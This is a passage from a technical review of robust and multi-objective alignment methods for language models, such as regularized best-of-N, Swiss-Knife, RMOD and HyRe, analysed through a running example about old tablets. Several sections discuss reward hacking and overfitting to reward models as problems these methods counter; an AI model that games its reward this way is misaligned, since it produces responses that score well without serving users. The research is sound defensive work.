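minus a smaller term that is the same for every candidate. Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the response's ratings, and $c$ is a constant. Choosing the response with the highest lower bound therefore means penalizing disagreement, and the penalty should grow slowly with the number of candidates. With $\delta=0.05$, going from 4 candidates to 64 increases it by about 28%. More ratings per response reduce this penalty. They don't reduce the entropic penalty, which reflects real differences between raters.

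DARC-$\epsilon$ had a less consistent benefit when combined with models trained by two versions of DPO that allow for mislabelled comparisons. The average human rating rose from 7.80 to 8.03 with one version and fell from 8.17 to 8.15 with the other, although disagreement decreased with both.

DARC can also hedge against reward-model errors by applying the same formula a second time. It calculates an entropic score from each reward model, then combines these scores so that the lowest count most. In a test with three reward models, DARC-$\epsilon$ beat best-of-K on 296 prompts, tied on 168 and lost on 36. The test used the same three models to select and judge the responses, so it can't detect an error that all three share. If the models were trained to estimate the same quality, this second step protects against a faulty model rather than against poor results for a user with unusual preferences.

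### Staying close to the reference model

Regularized best-of-N also guards against a faulty reward model, but needs only one reward model. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a response earns a high score without being good. The system subtracts a penalty from each response's reward, then chooses the response with the highest result.

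In one version the penalty is $\beta$ times a KL divergence. A system that returns a single response puts all its probability on that response, so the divergence from the reference model is $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and the rule becomes

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{k}\;\big[r(x,y_k)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)\big].$$

This favours responses that the reference model is likely to generate. It also tends to favour short ones, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. The other version uses a Wasserstein distance, which compares numerical representations of the responses, and penalizes each response by its average distance from the whole sample.

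These penalties make sense if the reward model is most likely to overrate unusual responses, but they can lead to worse choices when users differ. In the tablet example, the reference model writes A 60% of the time, so both penalties are likely to favour A, whether or not the user can safely follow full instructions.

Ichihara and colleagues explain why the penalty makes the choice robust by letting the system pick a response at random from a policy $\pi$ over the candidates. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates response $y$, and allow any pattern of errors that satisfies

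$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\le 1.$$

Because the logarithm is concave, no allowed pattern can inflate the policy's average reward by more than $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The pattern $\Delta=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ inflates it by exactly that amount. Subtracting the KL penalty from the average reward therefore gives the policy's worst-case reward, so the policy that maximizes the penalized reward also maximizes the worst-case reward.

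For example, take two candidates with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 that are equally likely under the reference model, and let $\beta=0.5$. The best policy picks the first 69% of the time. With the most damaging errors, the first reward is 0.16 too high and the second is 0.24 too low, so both candidates are really worth 0.74 and the system gains nothing by preferring one.

The objective is the standard KL-regularized one, limited to the sampled candidates, so ordinary RLHF has a version of the same protection. The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to the original rule, which always returns the top candidate. In experiments on the AlpacaFarm and Anthropic hh-rlhf preference datasets, the randomized method outperformed many existing ones. A much simpler rule that adjusts for response length matched or outperformed earlier methods, which may mean that overrating long answers was a large part of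 the problem.

This uncertainty set contains one true reward function, which all users share and the reward model estimates imperfectly. The errors can be larger for rarer responses. A response with probability 1/2 under the reference model can be overrated by at most $0.69\beta$, and one with probability 1/1000 by at most $6.9\beta$. Some allowed pattern of errors might happen to match a cautious patient's preferences, but the set isn't based on evidence about patients.

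### Comparing candidates in pairs

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, compare candidates with one another instead of relying on their absolute scores. Their method takes the weights on the criteria as given. It first puts each criterion's scores on a common scale, then combines them into a weighted score $\mu_i$ with an uncertainty $\sigma_i$ for each candidate. It rates the candidates by

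$$R_i=\sum_{j\ne i}g\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{s(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)}\right),$$

where $g$ is an increasing function with $g(-u)=-g(u)$, and $s$ grows with the uncertainty of the two scores. Each term is the result of a match between two candidates, and a lead counts for less when the scores are uncertain. Karmakar and colleagues show that any rating of this kind follows from six requirements. For instance, adding a constant to every score must not change the ranking, and each rating must be a sum of separate pairwise results.

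Their stability theorem concerns contaminated rewards, which are scores that an adversary has shifted by a limited amount. A system that always picks the highest-scoring candidate can switch to another one if the errors exceed half the top candidate's lead. With scores of 0.50 and 0.48, errors of just over 0.01 are enough. If the system instead picks a candidate at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the scores, those probabilities change by no more than a fixed multiple of the error. If there are seven candidates, the temperature is 8, $g$ is a normal curve and $s$ is never below 1, an error of 0.1 can move at most 6% of the probability.

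Most of this stability comes from the random choice rather than the pairwise comparisons. If the random choice is based directly on the scores, its probabilities also change gradually, whereas always picking the highest-rated candidate can still cause abrupt switches. When all candidates are equally uncertain, the ratings rank them in the same order as the scores do. The theorem doesn't fully cover the system that Karmakar and colleagues tested, which rescales the ratings to a standard spread before it chooses. If the candidates are nearly tied, rescaling can turn a tiny error into a large difference.

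The experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B with separate scorers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and selected each response one step at a time. A larger Qwen model judged the answers to 120 prompts under seven sets of weights. Swiss-Knife averaged 0.797 on a combined measure of quality, safety and honesty, against 0.750 for the unmodified model and 0.742 for best-of-N. It scored slightly lower than the unmodified model on safety, 0.964 against 0.975, and generated only 2.1 tokens per second, compared with 24.5.

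Putting the scores on a common scale mattered because the harmlessness scores varied about six times as much as the honesty scores. Without rescaling, equal weights would have given honesty only about 9% of the influence. Removing the rescaling lowered the combined measure from 0.741 to 0.524 on half of the prompts. Group-robust best-of-K has a similar problem, because if the criteria have the same average score but very different spreads, the one with the widest spread will usually have the lowest score.

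Swiss-Knife accounts for uncertainty in the scores, and its theorem does not cover a user whose weights differ from the ones the developer entered. In practice the weights had little effect. Putting all the weight on honesty produced an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 from two of the mixed settings, and the combined measure varied no more across the seven settings than it did for the unmodified model, which ignores the weights. Whether a developer guesses a user's priorities correctly would therefore make little difference with this system.

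## Reweighting criteria while a response is written

Suppose the model has written only the opening of its answer to the user with the old tablets. One possible next sentence explains how to check the strength on the label, and another gives the number of an out-of-hours pharmacy. A developer who selects among complete responses has to wait for the model to finish both answers. Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), which Son and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, chooses between the two sentences immediately. It adds the chosen sentence to the response, recalculates the criteria's weights, and chooses again.

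### Scoring an unfinished response

Reward models score complete responses, so the system needs an estimate of where each opening is likely to lead. A value function provides one. For criterion $g$ and unfinished text $s$, it is the average score that the response would get if the reference model wrote the rest:

$$V_g(x,s)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,s)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big],$$

where $y$ is a complete response that begins with $s$. If the reference model would turn an opening into response A half the time and response C half the time, the opening has a value of 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.35 for harmlessness.

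In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a predictor of this kind for attributes such as formality. They labelled finished texts as formal or informal, then trained a classifier to predict the label from every opening portion of each text. During generation, they multiplied the language model's probability for each possible next token by the classifier's probability that the finished text would be formal. The classifier can favour words that help meet a requirement only later in the text. In one test, the model had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". It wrote "pretty" as the eighth and ninth syllables, which left room for "clear" as the tenth. The method met the requirements for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on 44% of 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for the original model.

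RMOD uses the same recipe with numerical rewards. Its value functions learn to predict the final reward from each opening portion of a response, and training minimizes the squared error. If the prediction for opening $s$ is $v$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-r_g)^2\mid s\big]=\big(v-V_g(x,s)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(r_g\mid s).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $v$, so the best prediction is the value itself. This works only if the training responses come from the reference model, so Son and colleagues use that model to generate four responses to each training prompt.

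*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents two ways to steer a model with such a function without changing the model's parameters. The first, which SITAlign also uses, multiplies the reference model's probability for each possible next token $z$ by $\exp(\lambda V(x,s,z))$ and rescales. A larger $\lambda$ steers the text more strongly. The second, blockwise best-of-K, samples $K$ continuations of $B$ tokens, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats. It lets the user start reading after the first block, and it matched the reward of ordinary best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates. Mudgal and colleagues also combined several value functions at fixed weights. RMOD also works in blocks but recalculates the weights at every step.

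An average value can hide large differences among the possible endings. Suppose an opening leads to A half the time and D half the time. Its values are 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.45 for harmlessness, so its lowest value is 0.45, the same as for an opening that always leads to B. But the finished response's lowest score will be either 0.30 or 0.20.

The value function also assumes that the reference model will write the rest of the response, although the system will keep steering it. If an opening leads to a reward of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, its value is 0.5. A system that can steer towards the better ending should rate the opening higher. The exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective for complete responses replaces the average with $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]$, which is about 0.83 here when $\lambda$ is 10. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token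 objective is more restrictive than the one for complete responses.

### A game between the policy and the weights

At each step, RMOD looks for a distribution $\pi$ over the next block $z$. Writing $V_g(z)$ for the value of the response so far with $z$ added, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\;\lambda\sum_{g=1}^{G}w_g\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[V_g(z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

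where $w$ can be any set of preference weights. The parameter $\lambda$ multiplies the reward instead of the KL penalty, so it corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the earlier objective.

This is a game in which one player chooses the policy and an opponent then chooses the weights that lower its score the most. The weights are therefore not an estimate of what the user wants. Reversing the order would not change the value of the game, although moving second is normally an advantage. This follows from a minimax theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958, which applies because the objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, and mixing two permitted choices always gives another permitted choice.

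The reversed problem is easier because the best policy for fixed weights has an exact formula. Let

$$\pi_w(z)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\exp\big(\lambda\sum_g w_gV_g(z)\big)}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_g w_gV_g(z)\Big)\Big].$$

As with a single reward, the objective equals $\log Z(w)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)$, so $\pi_w$ is the best response to the weights. With that policy in place, the objective is just $\log Z(w)$, and the opponent's problem is

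$$w^*=\arg\min_w\,\log Z(w).$$

The logarithm of an average of exponentials is convex in $w$ when the exponents are linear in $w$, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The search is also small because it covers only one weight per criterion, rather than the enormous number of possible blocks.

The derivative of $\log Z(w)$ with respect to $w_g$ is $\lambda$ times the average value of criterion $g$ under $\pi_w$. At the minimum, all criteria with positive weight therefore have the same average value, and any criterion with zero weight has an average at least as high. If helpfulness had positive weight and a higher average than harmlessness, the opponent could lower $\log Z(w)$ by moving weight from helpfulness to harmlessness.

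*MAVIS* (2025), which also guides generation with value models, lists RMOD alongside SITAlign among the methods that balance several criteria without fine-tuning. Both change the weights during generation. SITAlign gives a criterion more weight when it risks missing its threshold, and RMOD does so when the criterion falls behind the others.

### From the equations to an algorithm

The system cannot evaluate every possible block, so it draws $K$ blocks of $B$ tokens from the reference model and uses the value functions to score each one on every criterion. It starts with equal weights and updates them a fixed number of times to lower $Z(w)$, which it estimates from the sampled blocks. It then appends the block with the highest weighted value, $\sum_g w_gV_g(z)$, and repeats these steps from the longer text.

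With $K=16$ and $B=16$, a response of 256 tokens takes 16 rounds. The reference model generates 4,096 tokens in total, as many as for ordinary best-of-16, and the system needs 256 predictions for each criterion.

Selecting repeatedly can change the output much more than selecting once. Best-of-16 can multiply a response's probability by at most 16, but 16 rounds with four candidates each can multiply it by up to $4^{16}$, about 4.3 billion. This helps explain why RMOD with four candidates per block achieved a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16 in one of Son and colleagues' tests.

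It also allows the output to move much further from the reference model. Mudgal and colleagues' upper limit on the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks. For 16 rounds of 16 candidates it is about 29, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. They restricted their tests to divergences below 10 because larger ones bring significant signs of overfitting to the reward model. RMOD's actual divergence may be far below the limit, but the $\lambda$ in the objective does little to control it. Once the system has computed the weights, $\lambda$ has no further effect, because multiplying every weighted value by it doesn't change which block scores highest. The number of candidates and the length of the blocks determine how far the output can move.

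### What lambda does to the weights

Son and colleagues tested values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. RMOD behaved much like decoding with equal weights when $\lambda$ was low, and concentrated on harmlessness, the criterion with the lowest reward, when $\lambda$ was high. Their theoretical account of the weights predicts the same pattern.

The exact solution doesn't always follow it. When $\lambda$ is small,

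$$\log Z(w)\approx\lambda\sum_g w_g\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[V_g(z)\big],$$

and the opponent can minimize the sum by putting all the weight on the criterion with the lowest average. If the four responses about the tablets are equally likely, helpfulness averages 0.575 and harmlessness about 0.44. Harmlessness then gets all the weight until $\lambda$ reaches about 3.4. The weight on helpfulness rises to 0.20 at $\lambda=10$ and 0.25 at $\lambda=20$, so in this example a larger $\lambda$ makes the weights more even.

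The behaviour in the tests probably comes from how the algorithm searches for the weights. It starts with equal weights and makes a limited number of updates, whose size depends on $\lambda$. In practice, $\lambda$ therefore works partly as a step size, and when it is small, the weights stay nearly equal.

The published update has a further problem. It changes each weight by

$$w_g\leftarrow w_g\exp\Big(-\eta\lambda\,w_g\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\lambda\sum_j w_jV_j(z)}\,V_g(z)\Big]\Big),$$

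where $\eta$ is the step size. The derivation ignores the requirement that the weights sum to one, which leaves an extra $w_g$ inside the exponential. If the system rescales the weights after each update, they stop changing when $w_g$ times the average value is equal across criteria. The correct stopping point is where the average values themselves are equal. For the tablet responses at $\lambda=10$, small updates of this kind settle at a helpfulness weight of about 0.38 instead of 0.20.

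An appendix to the paper describes an alternative that omits the extra factor and is based on Hedge, a standard algorithm for learning in games. Its average weights do approach the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of updates. The factor therefore changes the result, although Son and colleagues treat it as a small difference between two similar methods.

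A smaller concern is that the published formula for estimating $Z(w)$ from samples weights each sampled block's contribution by the block's probability under the reference model. Likely blocks already appear in the sample more often, so this counts their probability twice. An ordinary average over the $K$ blocks would give a correct estimate.

### Does the highest-scoring block protect the user?

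The equilibrium policy $\pi_{w^*}$ chooses a block at random, but RMOD always returns the one with the highest weighted value of the $K$ sampled blocks. Son and colleagues justify this by noting that computing the exact policy would mean evaluating every possible block, while reusing the sampled blocks requires no further calls to the reference model or the value functions.

That is a good reason to reuse the sample, but not to take the top block. The system already has the values it needs to pick one of the $K$ blocks at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\sum_g w_gV_g(z))$. This would approximate the equilibrium policy with almost no extra computation.

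The tablet responses show how much the choice can matter. An independent calculation, not taken from the paper, treats the four complete responses as equally likely blocks, sets $\lambda$ to 10 and solves for the weights exactly. It gives helpfulness a weight of 0.196 and harmlessness a weight of 0.804.

| Response | Weighted score | Probability under the equilibrium policy | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
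| A | 0.418 | 15% | 0.30 |
| B | 0.460 | 22% | 0.45 |
| C | 0.459 | 22% | 0.40 |
| D | 0.521 | 41% | 0.20 |

The equilibrium policy averages about 0.479 on both criteria, more than the 0.45 that B guarantees. It sends responses other than D 59% of the time to make up for D's poor helpfulness. RMOD's last step sends D every time, so the user gets only a phone number, with a lowest score of 0.20, even though B was in the sample.

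Changing $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem. With exact weights, RMOD selects D until $\lambda$ reaches about 128, and C after that. With the weight of 0.38 from the published update, it selects A, the full instructions with almost no warning. The last step can never return B, because it picks the response with the highest weighted score, and B never has the highest score under any set of weights. When each block is a complete response, RMOD can therefore return a different response from group-robust best-of-K, which would return B.

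Drawing at random from the equilibrium policy would restore the balance between the averages, but it would still often give a user a poor response. The lowest score of a user's response would average only about 0.31. A developer who wants every response to have a high lowest score could instead apply the rule from group-robust best-of-K to the sampled blocks and choose the one whose lowest value is highest, which requires neither weights nor $\lambda$. Averaging can still distort this choice when responses are unfinished, since an opening that leads to either A or D can look as safe as one that leads to B.

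RMOD may do better over many short blocks than in a single choice. If one block makes the answer too cautious, its predicted helpfulness falls, and the next round can give helpfulness more weight. Alternating between criteria could partly substitute for randomization within a single response. In one example from Son and colleagues, the weights moved mainly between conciseness and honesty as the response grew. In another, conciseness had most of the weight, but helpfulness gained some at the beginning and end, which kept the answer from becoming too short to be useful. RMOD can't make this kind of correction once the response has ended, for example if an early block refuses the request and stops there.

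Always taking the top block also makes the output sensitive to small errors in the value functions, a problem Karmakar and colleagues point out for deterministic selection in general. In the example, the weighted scores of B and C differ by less than 0.001, so if D were missing from the sample, a tiny error would be enough to change which one is chosen. Karmakar and colleagues report that their randomized system reduced judged toxicity by 47% compared with a deterministic baseline, but they did not test RMOD's weights.

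### Tests with a small model

All the main experiments used gemma-2-2b-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. One set of prompts tested helpfulness and harmlessness. A second, UltraFeedback, tested conciseness, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For the third set, ValuePrism, the model commented on a situation in one sentence, and a reward model estimated how strongly the comment supported values such as autonomy, justice and compassion.

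On UltraFeedback, Son and colleagues standardized each criterion's scores using the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the reference model's responses to the training prompts, so zero meant typical performance for that model. This lets the worst-case rule compare criteria on a common scale, but it assumes that typical performance is equally acceptable on every criterion.

The main measure was the worst-case win rate, the share of prompts on which a response's lowest criterion score is higher than the lowest score of the reference model's response. The two lowest scores can come from different criteria. The reference model would win about half the time against another of its own responses, so 50% indicates no improvement.

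| Method | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% |
| Distilled RMOD | 57.9% |
| Controlled decoding with equal weights | 57.6% |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization with equal weights | 54.6% |
| DPO with equal weights | 52.8% |

RMOD comes first, but it leads controlled decoding with equal weights by only 1.5 percentage points, or about 15 wins per 1,000 prompts. With about 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, roughly the size of the gap. Testing both methods on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the gap would be twice its standard error only if the methods had different outcomes on at most 56 of every 1,000 prompts. That is unlikely when both generate text by random sampling.

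Equal weights account for 7.6 of the 9.1 points by which RMOD exceeds 50%, so most of the improvement seems to come from choosing blocks with value functions rather than from the worst-case weights. Son and colleagues also report worst-case win rates up to 20% higher than baselines on the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, but those baselines include methods that optimize only one of the two criteria. A method that ignores harmlessness is easy to beat on this measure when harmlessness is often the lowest score.

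RMOD's lead over the fine-tuned models is larger, at 4.5 points for Group Relative Policy Optimization and 6.3 for DPO. The models differ in budget as well as method, since RMOD generates many candidate blocks for every response and the fine-tuned models generate one response. Both fine-tuned models in the table optimized a reward that weighted the criteria equally. Son and colleagues also describe training with Group Relative Policy Optimization on the reward for the lowest-scoring criterion, which is closer to RMOD's objective.

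The same reward models judged the responses and supplied the scores that the value functions learned to predict. If a reward model overrates a certain kind of text, RMOD can learn to produce more of it and the win rate will rise. Son and colleagues acknowledge that biased rewards and inaccurate value functions can affect the method.

The UltraFeedback results also show that the worst-case rule can lower some scores while raising the lowest one. Conciseness often had the lowest score, and RMOD improved it by writing shorter answers. In one example, RMOD and equal weights both explained the analogy "Digestion is to food as coding is to software development", but RMOD used fewer words. In another, RMOD scored much higher on conciseness and also put weight on instruction following, but it scored slightly lower than equal weights on truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Raising the lowest score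 in this way helps a user who mainly wants a short answer, but may not help one who needs an accurate answer.

### Shorter blocks and longer lists of criteria

Shorter blocks let the system adjust the response more often, but leave the value functions less new text to evaluate. On the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, RMOD's worst-case win rate rose as the block length fell from 256 tokens to 16. On UltraFeedback, where Son and colleagues also tried shorter blocks, 16 and 32 tokens worked best and four tokens worked worst. They suggest that the value functions may distinguish poorly between such short continuations.

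Worst-case reward also fell for both RMOD and equal weights as the number of criteria increased. On ValuePrism, Son and colleagues added values in order of how often they appear in the dataset, starting with autonomy and the right to life and ending with ten values. RMOD outperformed equal weights by a similar margin throughout. One explanation they offer for the decline is that with more criteria, improving one is more likely to harm several others.

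The decline is partly arithmetic, because adding a criterion can never raise a given response's lowest score. If the scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the lowest of two would average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten would average 1.54 below.

The choice of criteria also mattered. When Son and colleagues added the values in reverse order, the worst-case reward was already much lower with only two values. They conclude that one particularly difficult criterion caused the drop in the original order when they went from eight values to ten by adding responsibility and the right to property. The results therefore don't support a general limit on how many criteria RMOD can handle.

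### Computing time and the distilled version

RMOD took 3.28 seconds to generate 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 seconds for controlled decoding and 0.32 seconds for a single response from the model. The search for weights adds only about 4% to the time for controlled decoding, and most of the remaining time goes to sampling and scoring the blocks. At these speeds, a 300-token answer about the tablets would take almost ten seconds with RMOD and about one second as a single response. The user can read the early blocks while the system works on the later ones, which makes the delay easier to tolerate than with best-of-K, but the developer still pays for all the computation.

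Distillation avoids most of this slowdown by training a model to reproduce the outputs of a slower system. The distilled version of RMOD writes one response in the ordinary way, without candidate blocks or value functions, so it should run at about the speed of the original model. Its worst-case win rate was 57.9%, 1.2 points below full RMOD and almost the same as controlled decoding with equal weights, in roughly a tenth of the generation time. It also beat the equally weighted model trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization by 3.3 points, although that gap is only about one and a half times its standard error.

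A developer with many users would probably prefer the distilled model. But distillation turns RMOD into a form of training-time alignment, which makes the criteria harder to change. With full RMOD, adding a reward model for plain wording requires a new value function but no change to the language model. With the distilled version, the developer also has to generate a new set of responses with RMOD and retrain the model.

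## Asking or inferring instead of hedging

Hedging gives the user a worse answer whenever their real priorities favor a different one. Suppose the user with the old tablets puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness. Response A, the full instructions, then scores 0.78 for them, while B, the worst-case choice, scores 0.49. A developer who knew those weights could send A and would have no reason to guard against other users' weights.

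### Models that accept weights

Training a new model for every possible set of weights is impractical. Two cheaper methods train one model per criterion and combine the models once the user's weights are known. Rewarded soups averages their parameters,

$$\theta=\sum_g w_g\theta_g,$$

which produces a single model that costs no more to run than any of the originals. The models must share an architecture and a starting point. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine the models' output probabilities instead. At each step their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), picks the next token $z$ that maximizes

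$$\prod_g \pi_g(z\mid x,s)^{w_g},$$

where $s$ is the text so far. The models only need to split text into the same tokens, so they can differ in size.

MPO uses the same kind of product but searches for the weights itself. In MOD they come from the user. If each $\pi_g$ is the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same KL penalty and reference model, then for complete responses

$$\prod_g\pi_g(y\mid x)^{w_g}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_g w_g r_g(x,y)\Big),$$

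because the weights sum to one. The right-hand side is the policy that training on the weighted reward would have produced. Parameter averaging has no such guarantee, and Shi and colleagues show that the best policy may lie outside the range that averaging can reach. MOD's token-by-token version is also an approximation, because it ignores how well the models will agree about the rest of the response.

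In the MPO example, the helpful policy gives A, C and D probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the harmless policy gives them 5%, 25% and 70%. If each response were a single token, MOD would choose A when the weight on helpfulness is above about 0.61, D when it is below about 0.39, and C in between.

In tests with Llama 2 7B models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter averaging when all three criteria had equal weight. A model retrained for each set of preference weights still did better at balancing harmlessness with humour. MOD has to run every model for each token, so it takes more memory and computation than parameter averaging.

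### Known weights that are rare in training

A model that accepts preference weights may handle common ones well and unusual ones badly. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) address this with Robust Preference Selection (RPS) in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*. They represent a user's weights on helpfulness and verbosity as a direction $v=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. A user at $\theta=10°$ cares almost entirely about helpfulness, and a user at $\theta=45°$ cares equally about both.

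RPS picks five directions within 30° of the user's and puts each into the prompt for one response. It then scores all five responses with the user's original weights and returns the best. The baseline generates five responses from the user's exact direction and selects the best in the same way.

GPT-4o-mini judged the comparisons. With a model trained to follow preference directions, RPS won 55.1% of comparisons on the UltraFeedback prompts at 10° and 69.1% at 45°, where the requested weights were further from the training data. With a DPO model and an instruction-tuned model, it won only about 52% on the same prompts. The instruction-tuned model's results on another dataset, HelpSteer2, are harder to interpret. RPS's win rate rises to 94.3% at 45°, and the paper reports an average of 67.3% in the text but 65.4% in a table, while the figures for the eight directions average 68.0%.

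Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that neighbouring directions give a better best response. They assume that responses from those directions have a higher average score, but the proof needs the whole distribution of scores to be better. Suppose a neighbouring direction always gives a response worth 0.6, while the exact direction gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The neighbour has the higher average, but the best of five responses is worth 0.6 from the neighbour and about 0.97 on average from the exact direction. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* states that the result requires nearby directions to be better trained and scores to change smoothly with direction. Neither condition limits how widely the scores vary, so this example is still possible.

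RPS makes a model more reliable for a user whose weights the developer already knows, but it doesn't protect a user whose weights are unknown, because it uses those weights to choose the final response. If the developer enters the wrong weights, RPS will try to pick the best response for someone with different preferences.

### Inferring preferences from a few choices

Regan and Boutilier note that people find it extremely difficult to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences. Few can say, for example, what percentage of their concern goes to safety. Choosing between two responses is easier, and a system can use those choices to estimate what the user values.

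Lee and colleagues do this with Hypothesis Reweighting (HyRe), using the many-headed reward model described earlier. The heads start with equal weights. The user, or someone who represents the intended use, labels a few comparisons, and head $k$ gets the weight

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

where $L_k$ is the number of comparisons the head got wrong. Each mistake therefore divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. If 10 of 100 heads get all five comparisons right and the other 90 get two wrong, the share of the weight held by the first 10 rises from 10% to 45%.

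Counting mistakes works better than the usual logarithmic loss, which can almost eliminate a good head because of one mislabelled comparison. On one dataset of prompts that a model should refuse, counting mistakes gave 71% accuracy after ten examples, compared with 62% for the logarithmic loss. The update needs no retraining, and 100 heads add only 0.03% to the parameters of a 2-billion-parameter reward model.

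The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with a separate set of examples for each type of data.

| Weights on the heads | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model, no extra heads | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 example | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 examples | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 examples | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best weights, chosen using the test data | 93.1% | 97.2% |

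With the smaller model, one example made the result worse than equal weights, and five barely beat the original reward model. In a separate test that used the heads to pick the best of several summaries, one example again did slightly worse than equal weights (a 60.0% win rate against 61.4%), while sixteen reached 63.5%. Lee and colleagues report a 20% improvement in accuracy across 32 preference datasets. Many of these datasets represent a kind of task or a stated criterion, so their preferences are probably more consistent than one person's choices on many subjects.

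HyRe keeps the heads fixed and changes only their weights. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, propose, also trains the starting weights so that a few choices will be enough to adapt them. User $u$'s reward is $\sum_k w_{u,k}\phi_k(x,y)$, where the $\phi_k$ are base reward functions that everyone shares. The main experiments use just two. A new user begins with the learned weights $w_0$, and a gradient step on one choice changes them to

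$$w_u=w_0+\alpha\,\sigma(-w_0\cdot\Delta)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ lists how much higher the preferred response scores than the rejected one on each base function, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The step is larger when $w_0$ predicted the wrong choice.

During training, the algorithm takes such a step for each user with some of that user's choices, then measures the loss on the rest. It adjusts $w_0$ and the base functions to reduce this second loss. To help users who are hard to fit, it multiplies each user's loss $L_u$ by $\sigma((L_u-\tau)/\gamma)$. The threshold $\tau$ separates the hardest users in the current batch from the others, and $\gamma=0.5$ makes the multiplier change gradually around it. The multiplier is 0.5 for a user at the threshold and 0.73 for one whose loss is 0.5 higher. The main experiments process two users at a time, so the algorithm judges each user's difficulty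 relative to only one other user.

Putting more emphasis on difficult users did not always help them. Cai and colleagues got lower accuracy, both overall and for the worst-served users, when they concentrated on the hardest 10% of each batch than when they concentrated on the hardest 50%. A high loss can come from inconsistent choices as well as unusual tastes, and no weighting can make inconsistent choices predictable.

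MRM predicted users' choices about 1.5% better, in relative terms, than the best alternative on PRISM and on a set of Reddit summaries, but it used a newer pretrained reward model than most of the alternatives did. With the older reward model, MRM predicted 64.9% of PRISM choices, compared with 64.4% for a single reward model shared by all users. Six other personalized methods tried to infer new PRISM users' preferences from a few conversations, and only one beat the single model, by 0.3 percentage points.

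MRM's accuracy was 37.9%, worse than guessing, for the tenth of new PRISM users on whom it did worst. But each user supplied only a few test conversations, and users were sorted by those same test results, so some fell into the bottom tenth partly by chance. The last column below is an independent calculation that assumes every user has ten test comparisons and a true accuracy of 65%.

| Users | MRM's accuracy | Expected from chance alone |
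|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 44% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 53% |

The actual number of comparisons may differ, but the close match means these figures can't show that the method fails particular people. Testing that would require ranking users on one set of choices and measuring the method's accuracy for them on another.

### When a question is worth asking

If the history is too thin, the system can ask. Regret gives a way to decide whether the answer would be worth the interruption. Let $W$ be the possible weights, and let $\mathrm{MMR}(W)$ be the smallest maximum regret that any available response achieves over them. A yes-or-no question splits $W$ into $W_{\text{yes}}$ and $W_{\text{no}}$, and reduces the largest regret by at least

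$$\mathrm{MMR}(W)-\max\big\{\mathrm{MMR}(W_{\text{yes}}),\,\mathrm{MMR}(W_{\text{no}})\big\}.$$

A cautious developer can ask when this reduction exceeds the cost of the user's time, measured on the same scale.

For the tablets, C has the smallest maximum regret, 0.20. The system could ask whether the user would rather have full instructions (A) or only the number of an out-of-hours service (D). A user who prefers A must put more than 30% of the weight on helpfulness, and one who prefers D must put less.

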